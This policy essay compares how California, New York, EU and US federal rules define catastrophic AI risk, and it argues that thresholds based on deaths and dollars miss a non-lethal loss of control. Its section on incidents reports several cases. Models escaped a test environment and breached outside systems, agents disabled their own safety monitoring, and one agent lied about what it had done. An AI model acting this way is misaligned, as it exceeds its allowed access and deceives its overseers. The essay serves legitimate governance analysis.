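The deception trigger is the only one that requires neither an injury nor a billion-dollar loss, so it is the closest SB 53 comes to covering a non-lethal loss of control. But it applies only if the deception shows that a harm of the size in the definition has become materially more likely, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has. The trigger also covers only deception of the developer, so systematic deception of users, or of a government relying on the model, would not meet it.

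The legislators did consider loss of control, which their findings list with hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophic risk. They also require large developers to assess the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. The state might learn from these summaries about an escape that hurt nobody, but in confidence and some months late.

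The definition of catastrophic risk will probably be slow to change. Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the Act covers, but no one is required to do the same for catastrophic risk.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

The numbers go back to SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered weapons that cause mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct, and "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the $500 million figure and a similar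 catch-all.

SB 1047 would also have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or its weights escaping, even if no one had been hurt. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, presented the bill as a framework for oversight against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". But the bill did not list loss of control as a separate category of critical harm.

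An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader than the final law. In July 2025, the draft set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, any loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, and any use of deception by a model to subvert its developer's monitoring, whether or not this raised the risk of a catastrophe. The committee also wanted developers to disclose whether they could still shut down their models in an emergency.

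By September, legislators had removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" and the disclosure about shutdown. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cuts they made to meet opponents' concerns, including reducing some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Legislators also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, which made the law stricter about deaths and injuries even as they loosened its treatment of loss of control that causes neither.

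New York took a similar approach. The first text of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. But companies had to report some incidents even if no one had been hurt. These were a model acting without a user's request, an escape of the weights or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a spokesman for Senator Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, said reportable incidents could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". The text also prohibited companies from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

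Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four incident triggers almost word for word, and drops the earlier prohibition on deployment. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Starting in 2028, a new state office will be responsible for recommending changes to any part of the Act, so it will have a reason to reconsider the definition of harm.

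| Text | Casualties | Money | Incidents that count without an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Mass casualties | $500 million | Those that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Stolen weights, deception of the developer, loss of control that damages money or property |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, or a loss above $1 billion |
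| RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Those that give evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |

Even the older, wider triggers depended on deaths and dollars. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, an escape counted because it made mass casualties or huge losses more likely, so one that clearly endangered nobody would not have qualified. Legislators gave up the duty to report near misses, which make up most of the incidents so far.

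### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of harms. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of victims. Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always assess four risks, including loss of control over a model, and should consider others, such as threats to democratic processes.

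For the four mandatory risks, the Code requires companies to define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must be based at least partly on what a model can do, though companies may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The exploratory loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's compliance document are an example. This is an advance on SB 53, which lets companies choose their own thresholds and ties them to a number of deaths. But the only measurements the Code requires for loss of control are still of the model itself. Companies have to consider threats to democratic processes but don't have to define tiers for them.

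Reporting follows a different definition. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

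One death is enough under this definition, and there is no financial threshold. The item on fundamental rights requires no physical or financial harm, and no American statute discussed here has an equivalent. Loss of control isn't on the list. A model's escape that harmed nobody would be a serious incident only if the model also broke an obligation protecting fundamental rights, for instance by copying people's private data.

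The Code partly fills this gap. It sets deadlines for first reports: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. Its examples of a cybersecurity breach include a model that exfiltrates its own weights. A signatory whose model did this would have five days to tell the authorities, even if the copy then did nothing. This is the clearest trigger in any of these rules for model-level loss of control without a casualty. But the Code is voluntary, and the trigger covers escape over a network much better than a model that stops obeying without copying itself elsewhere.

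### Federal proposals in the United States

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that defines loss of control without reference to casualties or dollar losses. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system acts contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its operators didn't intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

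This definition has the opposite fault to SB 53's. Most of its seven items have no minimum size, so a chatbot that answers in English after a user has asked for French arguably meets it. If the definition triggered incident reports, a regulator would receive far too many. The senators' bill instead uses it for a testing programme, in which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems to find out how likely such scenarios are. Developers would have to take part and hand over a model's weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The lack of a minimum size matters less in testing, because the testers can decide what is worth measuring.

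The bill also lists "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse AI incident, alongside loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. No other American text discussed here treats a harm to society this way. The proposed tests seem unlikely to detect such erosion, since a model in a classified laboratory can't affect the labour market. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

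*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a later House bill, includes a test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A narrow definition of catastrophe does extra harm in a test like this, because if higher incomes count as a benefit but lost control doesn't count as a risk, a model that brings both will look better the more people depend on it.

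The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary, and its dated commitments concern how companies organise themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Companies can do all of this without a definition of harm, but auditors will eventually need to know which failures are serious, and the January standards are the obvious place to define that. If the standards use California's figures, federal policy will have the same gap.

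### Four incidents from 2026

In 2026, companies disclosed several events in which models went beyond what their operators intended. The results below come from comparing the legal texts with public accounts of these events, and are not a legal finding. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether a company filed one even if it wasn't required to.

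The breach at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two cases, OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Claude models entered real outside systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

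| Incident | SB 53, as enacted | SB 53, July 2025 draft | RAISE Act, 2025 text | EU Code | Hawley–Blumenthal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | Doubtful | Arguably | Possibly | Yes |
| Weakened monitoring | Doubtful | Possibly | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Claude in real systems | No | Possibly | Probably | Probably | Yes |

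In the clearest case, the breach at Hugging Face, a model evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which are on California's list. But there are no known injuries and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion, so neither the catastrophe trigger nor the loss-of-control trigger applies. Pho (2026) reached the same conclusion in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake. Under the July 2025 draft, the cost of the damage to Hugging Face could have been enough for the breach to qualify.

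Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so it falls well below every American threshold. Even if a lower threshold had made the breach reportable under SB 53, the Australian government could still have been left waiting to hear about it. Companies report to a Californian office, which may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law doesn't include foreign governments on that list or require a company to tell the victim.

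The weakened monitoring comes closest to qualifying under SB 53, because the deception trigger requires no injury. One of the agents falsely denied what it had done. Lawyers could dispute whether this was a deceptive technique for subverting the monitoring or a lie about it afterwards. Someone would also have to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be benign over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. A company that isn't sure what its agents were doing can conclude in good faith that the trigger has not been met. That is an odd result for a law on catastrophic risk, since an unexplained failure of monitoring is surely more worrying than an explained one.

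The Claude incidents don't meet the same trigger either, but for a different reason. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. SB 53 doesn't cover unwanted behaviour that involves no deception, injury or very large loss. The EU Code treats these cases more sensibly, because its item on cybersecurity breaches depends on what happened to the systems, whether or not the model lied. Each breach would still have to be serious, and the Code doesn't give a precise test for that.

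There is a reasonable case for narrow reporting triggers, because all four episodes became public without triggering a mandatory report, and an emergency office that receives hundreds of reports about harmless misbehaviour may overlook a serious one. But voluntary disclosure lets the company choose the timing, as happened in Australia. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

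SB 53 has one other way to cover non-lethal loss of control, which is to enforce companies' own promises. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise about loss of control can be enforced even though the statutory definition wouldn't have required it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used this argument against OpenAI. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If this reading of the law holds up, what a company writes in its framework matters more than the statute's 50-death threshold, and companies have a reason to write less in their frameworks.

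### The test case under each law

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act covers the hypothetical country, because its case involves no single incident, no casualty, no damaged property, and no model that has evaded anyone. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one would make no difference. Restoring the "course of conduct" wording from the July 2025 draft would remove only the single-incident obstacle. SB 1047 might have offered a slim chance of coverage through its catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security, but a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that a safe and prosperous country had suffered something comparable to a mass-casualty attack.

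The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of loss of control doesn't fit either, despite its breadth, because every system follows its instructions and accepts shutdown. The bill's item on civil liberties fits better, because voters who can't change how they are governed have arguably lost a liberty, even if they can still vote. But the bill would rely on model tests to detect this loss, and these models would pass them.

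The country would have more legal trouble if it belonged to the EU. EU data protection law restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the AI Act requires human oversight of many systems used in policing and credit. A country that left nearly all such decisions to machines would probably breach some of these rules, and each breach could count as a serious incident even without deaths or losses. The authorities would then receive a great many reports about individual loans and arrests, but the people filing them would not have to mention that voters could no longer reverse the arrangement. If parliament had authorised the automation with adequate safeguards for individuals, there might be few reports.

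## Why did the authors choose deaths and dollars?

Companies have said little about how they arrived at their figures. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out that the first frameworks set thresholds without explaining how they were chosen. He didn't blame the companies, since thorough research could have delayed the frameworks by years. Most of the reasons that companies and others have given since are good reasons for setting a high threshold, but weaker reasons for stating it only in deaths and dollars.

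### The stated reasons

OpenAI says it sets a high bar because the worst risks need the most attention, but that doesn't explain which kinds of harm should count. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, gives a fuller argument. Delaying or restricting a model deprives society of its benefits, so a precaution is worthwhile only if the expected damage it prevents outweighs the benefits lost. He therefore looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The damage also has to stay that high after people react. AI that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their detection after the first cases.

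This calculation needs a common unit, and money is the obvious one. Karnofsky's list includes AI that makes professional persuasion dramatically cheaper, measured for instance by the cost of changing one vote. He found it difficult to put a figure on the damage from manipulating an election, but included the threat because the harm was plausibly large enough. A dollar threshold can therefore cover a harm without casualties if someone is willing to judge its size without a precise figure.

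The Frontier Model Forum, whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the industry's view in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It argues that countries generally agree about the risks in these frameworks, whereas culture may affect how people see other harms from AI. This agreement is probably the best argument for counting deaths. Almost any government would call a thousand deaths a disaster, but some would consider the hypothetical country, with its rising incomes and obedient machines, a success.

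The forum also appeals to precedent in nuclear energy, finance and national security. It cites Britain's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. It also cites the definition used by FEMA, the US disaster agency, which includes disruption that severely affects "national morale, and/or government functions". Under this definition, which the industry itself cites, an event could be a catastrophe even if nobody died. But when the forum describes in its own words what the frameworks prioritise, it lists only severe harm to many people and large economic damage.

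Deaths are also easy to measure, which is why Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators may want to start with them. They point out that a common unit also makes it possible to treat biological and cyber risks consistently. They add that harms such as societal disruption shouldn't be neglected just because they are harder to measure, though these harms will first need suitable metrics. Most of the frameworks and laws that give figures have not moved beyond this starting point.

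Being able to count deaths is less of an advantage than it seems, because companies apply a framework before anything has gone wrong. A company deciding whether to release a model has to estimate the probability that the model will lead to thousands of deaths, and it can't check that estimate against a list of victims.

### How regulators limit accidents that kill many people

Regulators in other industries put numbers on both the number of deaths and their probability. They usually set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. For the second, they often use an F-N curve, where N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

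To draw the curve, analysts list the possible accidents and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. Then, for each N, they add up the frequencies of the accidents that would kill at least N people. Suppose a chemical plant could have a leak that kills 2 people once in 1,000 years, a fire that kills 20 once in 10,000 years, and a gas cloud that kills 1,000 once in 100,000 years. Over 100,000 years, the plant would average 111 accidents with at least 2 deaths, 11 with at least 20, and 1 with at least 1,000. Dividing these numbers by 100,000 gives the yearly frequencies for the curve.

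The regulator then compares the curve with two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and risks below the lower one are broadly acceptable. The operator has to keep reducing any risk between the two limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, write that companies widely use *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, to set these limits.

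Koessler and colleagues cite limits that British regulators set for transporting dangerous substances. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable, and a 1 in a million chance is acceptable. The gas cloud in the example falls between these limits, so the operator would have to keep looking for affordable ways to make it less likely.

These limits vary between countries. Switzerland's limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter than the British figures. For the same number of deaths, Switzerland regards 1 in a billion as unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion as acceptable. The two countries' limits cover different activities, which may explain part of the gap. According to the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the Netherlands and Flanders also use numerical limits, but Germany doesn't estimate frequencies. German regulators instead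 describe a set of reference accidents and require a safe distance between the plant and its neighbours. So a regulator can manage without a limit on the probability of deaths even in chemical safety, where deaths are easy to count.

F-N curves also leave out slow harm by design. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for hazardous sites, equates societal risk with "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Car crashes kill far more people in total than chemical plants do, but hardly any single crash kills many people. The "single incident" requirement in California's SB 53 also excludes slow harm, though it may not have been modelled on chemical-plant regulation.

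AI companies and lawmakers have borrowed only the N from this method, such as 50 deaths or "thousands", and specify no F. Karnofsky comes closer to the full method because he asks for a higher probability when the damage is smaller, but he states the probabilities in words rather than numbers.

Koessler and colleagues would carry over both halves, and they discuss what else an AI version has to specify:

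- The period could be twelve months, to match the business year, though they warn that someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon.
- The area may have to be the whole world, because companies sell their models everywhere.
- The threshold should usually refer to the risk that AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks.
- It could cover only first-order effects, which would include the victims of an attack but exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI.

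People in the hypothetical country take fifteen years to lose control, mostly through the decisions of ministries and banks. Counting only first-order effects that occur within twelve months would probably miss this loss entirely.

Another difficulty is the method. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds rest mainly on the principle of utility, which gives more weight to outcomes and general welfare than to processes and individual liberties. In the hypothetical country, outcomes are good, but people have lost a process. Regulators have to add other principles to a threshold deliberately, as they do when they require American oil and gas facilities to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

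A safety framework can also describe a harmful event in words and limit only its probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this where severity is hard to quantify, and gives the example of at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Aviation already works in a similar way. The United States limits failures that prevent safe flight and landing to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, regardless of how many passengers are on board. This is in effect a limit on losing control of an aircraft, and it works because everyone can recognise that event and because people usually die when it happens.

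### What the figures imply about the price of a life

If the authors had set the death and dollar figures in each definition in relation to each other, the two should represent roughly the same amount of harm. Economists compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from how much money people accept for taking small risks. Suppose each of 100,000 workers wants an extra $135 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death. Together they want $13.5 million for a risk that will kill one of them a year on average, so the value of a statistical life is $13.5 million. US agencies currently use values of about $13 million to $14 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

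| Definition | People | Money | The money in deaths, at $13.5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | $1 billion | About 74 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | $1 billion | About 74 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars, here $200 billion | About 15,000 |
| Karnofsky, lower figure | None | $10 billion | About 740 |
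| Karnofsky, higher figure | None | $100 billion | About 7,400 |

California's two figures match quite well, but this looks like a coincidence. While negotiating SB 53, legislators halved the number of people but kept the billion dollars. They would have had little reason to do that if they had derived one figure from the other. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, while US agencies value most injuries at a fraction of a death, so the threshold for people is lower in practice than the table suggests.

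OpenAI's thresholds for deaths and economic damage aren't equivalent. Two thousand deaths are worth about $27 billion, so a cyberattack that only destroys wealth has to do about seven times as much harm as a pathogen before OpenAI calls it severe. "Thousands" could mean 9,000, which would narrow the gap, but OpenAI also counts grave injuries, which widens it. A company might have a good reason to give deaths more weight than this valuation does, but OpenAI doesn't give one. It most likely picked two large round numbers separately.

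Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticizes Anthropic's first policy for not justifying its numbers. She asks why the threshold shouldn't be 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and who has the authority to decide. Without a justification, a company could argue for a higher number so that its system falls into a lower class of risk. Kasirzadeh wants international working groups to set the figures and consider how a definition could include societal disruption.

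The exchange rate also helps explain why deaths and dollars appear together so often. When people choose between jobs, they weigh small risks of death against pay, so economists can observe the price they put on those risks. No similar market exists for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the vote, so an author who wants to add up different harms will find an existing price for a death but not for lost control.

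### Exact figures, vague thresholds

Critics have found these policies vague outside the numerical definitions that make them look precise. Kasirzadeh judges the frameworks by two standards from the social sciences: validity, whether a measure captures what it is meant to, and reliability, whether different people get the same result using it. The frameworks have problems with both. Anthropic's first policy left its highest safety levels undefined, so nobody could say which models would belong at those levels.

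OpenAI's safeguards have the same problem. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls this standard "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. thezvi has nearly the opposite objection, that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. Both can be right, because OpenAI has strict criteria for which risks the framework covers but defines the required safeguards loosely.

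Anthropic conceded part of the point when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, saying that its capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. In April, Anthropic also had to clarify its threshold for automated AI research after readers found the wording unclear.

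Vagueness is a poor reason to leave out loss of control, because companies use biological thresholds that are also vague. But everybody knows what a deadly epidemic looks like, and the uncertainty is about whether a model could help cause one. With a society's loss of control, people also disagree about what the outcome would look like.

### Does every serious loss of control end in deaths?

Perhaps any loss of control bad enough to worry about will eventually kill people, in which case a definition based on deaths already covers it. Companies and regulators wouldn't have to wait for the deaths, since SB 53 covers foreseeable risks and the frameworks apply before harm occurs.

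The argument holds for the scenarios that worry many AI researchers most. A model that escapes, gathers resources and resists every attempt to stop it would probably come into violent conflict with people. A group that used AI to seize power by force would probably kill some of those who resisted. An assessor who takes these scenarios seriously can count the expected deaths, so a separate category for lost control would add little.

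The case for counting only deaths is weaker when a loss of control may not cause mass deaths. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 percent chance of mass deaths. It estimates a 3 percent chance that it will permanently lose control of a model, and thinks one in four such losses would lead to mass deaths. It counts only the resulting 0.75 percent risk, so it may go ahead despite the 3 percent chance of permanently losing control. Counting deaths is enough only if losses of control without mass deaths don't matter, which is the question in dispute. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay on forecasting, asks how likely an existential catastrophe is if people have lost control, which assumes that one doesn't always lead to the other.

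The argument fails when control and safety move in opposite directions. If AI systems ran hospitals, roads and power grids better than people did, handing over more decisions would mean fewer deaths, so a death count would improve as people lost control. The hypothetical country is such a case. Its successors might do something terrible in sixty years, when nobody can overrule the machines, but an assessor today could hardly call any resulting deaths foreseeable, and they might not come from a single incident.

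Deaths are also a poor trigger for reporting, because by the time an escaped model has hurt somebody, the authorities may have missed the chance to shut it down easily.

### Who is to blame

Another argument for counting deaths and dollars is that they are easier to trace to a particular developer. If a model helps a terrorist make a weapon, investigators can trace the deaths to the model and the company that built it. But if a country gradually hands its decisions to AI, they can't trace the loss of control to any one model, and it seems unfair to hold a single company responsible.

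Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Koessler and colleagues consider it a minimum requirement for AI risk thresholds. In the hypothetical country, no developer's model would meet this requirement, because the ministry would buy another if that one were withdrawn, even though the country couldn't have lost control if none of the models had been available. Koessler and colleagues also think thresholds for developers are especially justified where a single event does great harm and no other company further along the chain could be held accountable. Here many others could be, including the ministries and banks that bought the systems.

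Kasirzadeh thinks this kind of reasoning leaves out too much. Anthropic's first definition covered only devastation that a model directly caused. It would exclude an arms race over AI that made war more likely, and automation across many fields that together caused a catastrophe even though no single system was dangerous.

The problem also extends beyond slow social change. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", which can happen when each company compares its new model only with what is already available. Suppose ten developers each release a model in turn, and each model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by a tenth. The chance is then about 2.6 times what it was, though each developer added little. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. According to the forum, OpenAI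 would first have to confirm that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic now accepts that overall catastrophic risk depends on many developers. If a company can set thresholds for deaths it can only partly prevent, shared responsibility doesn't rule out thresholds for loss of human control. Governments similarly limit air pollution without tracing each death to a particular polluter.

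It is hard to blame any one developer for what happened to the hypothetical country. That is a good reason not to hold one developer liable, and perhaps a reason to keep the outcome out of a single company's framework. It doesn't justify a government ignoring the outcome, because a government can examine all the models together, along with the ministries that use them.

### Would commercial success trip the threshold?

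Some critics suspect commercial self-interest. A measure of how much people depend on AI would rise with sales, so a company that set a threshold for it would be limiting its own success. A threshold of thousands of deaths doesn't create this conflict, because a company's success doesn't depend on causing deaths.

This motive is an inference, since no document cited here shows a company rejecting a measure for that reason. The nearest published argument is in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five frameworks and found that none stated how much risk would remain acceptable after safeguards, and that several companies set aside dangers that were hard to define. They "suspect" that this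 is no coincidence, because an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. Their argument is about estimates of total risk, so applying it to measures of dependence is a further inference.

Companies have adopted some thresholds that they would reach by succeeding at their own goals. OpenAI rates a model "High" for self-improvement when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, which is close to what the company is trying to build. Anthropic has a threshold for automating its own research, and another that takes into account how heavily people rely on a system.

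The reply is good but incomplete. OpenAI's "High" level calls for tighter security, which costs money but doesn't stop the company from selling the model. Some of the higher thresholds could stop development, but a company can hope to add safeguards and continue. A limit on dependence might leave it with no remedy except to sell less.

A simpler explanation is that authors copy each other. OpenAI lists METR's original proposal, frontier safety laws and industry practice among the sources of its 2026 governance framework, which uses California's figures. Legislators, who don't sell AI, also chose deaths and dollars, though companies lobbied them over the wording. Koessler and colleagues, who worked at a research centre, suggested starting with deaths because they are easy to measure. Commercial interest may well have made companies less eager to look for a better measure, but authors would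 probably have started with deaths and dollars anyway.

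## Do definitions of existential risk include surviving without control?

For more than twenty years, philosophers who write about existential risk have counted some non-lethal outcomes as catastrophes. But they define catastrophe by lost potential, so a permanent loss of control qualifies only if it makes the future much worse than it could have been. Most forecasters and lawmakers who turned the idea into checkable criteria used deaths and economic output instead.

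### Lost potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A harm is "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently cripples them in a way that greatly reduces their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. A prisoner serving life may be healthy and well fed, so the category has included non-lethal loss of freedom from the start.

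An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity as a whole. It would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom says a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. He distinguishes four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
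- In a crunch, humans live on in some form but can never develop into "posthumanity", roughly a civilisation with abilities far beyond present ones.
- In a shriek, such a civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, such a civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

Of Bostrom's categories, only a bang has to involve mass deaths. His example of a crunch is a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible and so stops progress for good. He compares it to *Brave New World*, a novel in which most citizens are content. One of his shrieks is a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, which would be a permanent concentration of power.

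In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition. An existential risk was now one that threatened intelligent life from Earth with premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also gave the four classes plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three categories: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to a topic page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Ord divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. A society could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if most of its inhabitants were happy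 with it.

### When does a bad regime become a catastrophe?

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests the definitions on two totalitarian regimes. The first takes over the world, makes escape impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. Most of the damage comes before the eruption, and Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover. A definition that counts only extinction places it at the eruption.

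Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly classify the second regime, which leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It would be strange to say that no catastrophe has occurred, since people have the same reasons to avoid this regime as the first. But if humanity does escape, the loss was never permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a bad one is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80 percent chance of a good one. The expected value is 80. If the regime cuts that chance to 4 percent, the expected value falls to 4, and humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe even if it later escapes. If the regime later removes the last chance of escape, humanity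 suffers a second existential catastrophe.

By the same arithmetic, a peaceful loss of control could be a catastrophe on the day it becomes irreversible. Suppose every country lost control to AI systems as the hypothetical one did. If the systems are as likely as people were to produce a good future, the expected value is still 80 and there has been no catastrophe. But if there is a 60 percent chance that they will eventually ruin the future in a way that people could have prevented by keeping control, the expected value drops from 80 to 32, even though nobody has died and incomes are still rising.

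Of these definitions, only this one directly specifies how to treat a loss that is probably, but not certainly, permanent. It also requires the most information, and nobody knows the real figures that would replace 80 and 60. This problem is worse because Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the competing definitions, Greaves would instead use the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, so people can at least argue about the evidence. She also suggests, while admitting that she has no watertight argument, that on the best understanding of "potential", lost potential is equivalent to lost expected value.

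### Potential for what?

All these definitions require a judgement about what would have been good. Bostrom concedes that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He points out that many people alive today would like to survive long enough to become posthuman. If "desirable" includes this, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now living would have died before it. Bostrom leaves the problem unsolved, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord also leave it open by letting "value" stand for whatever people care about.

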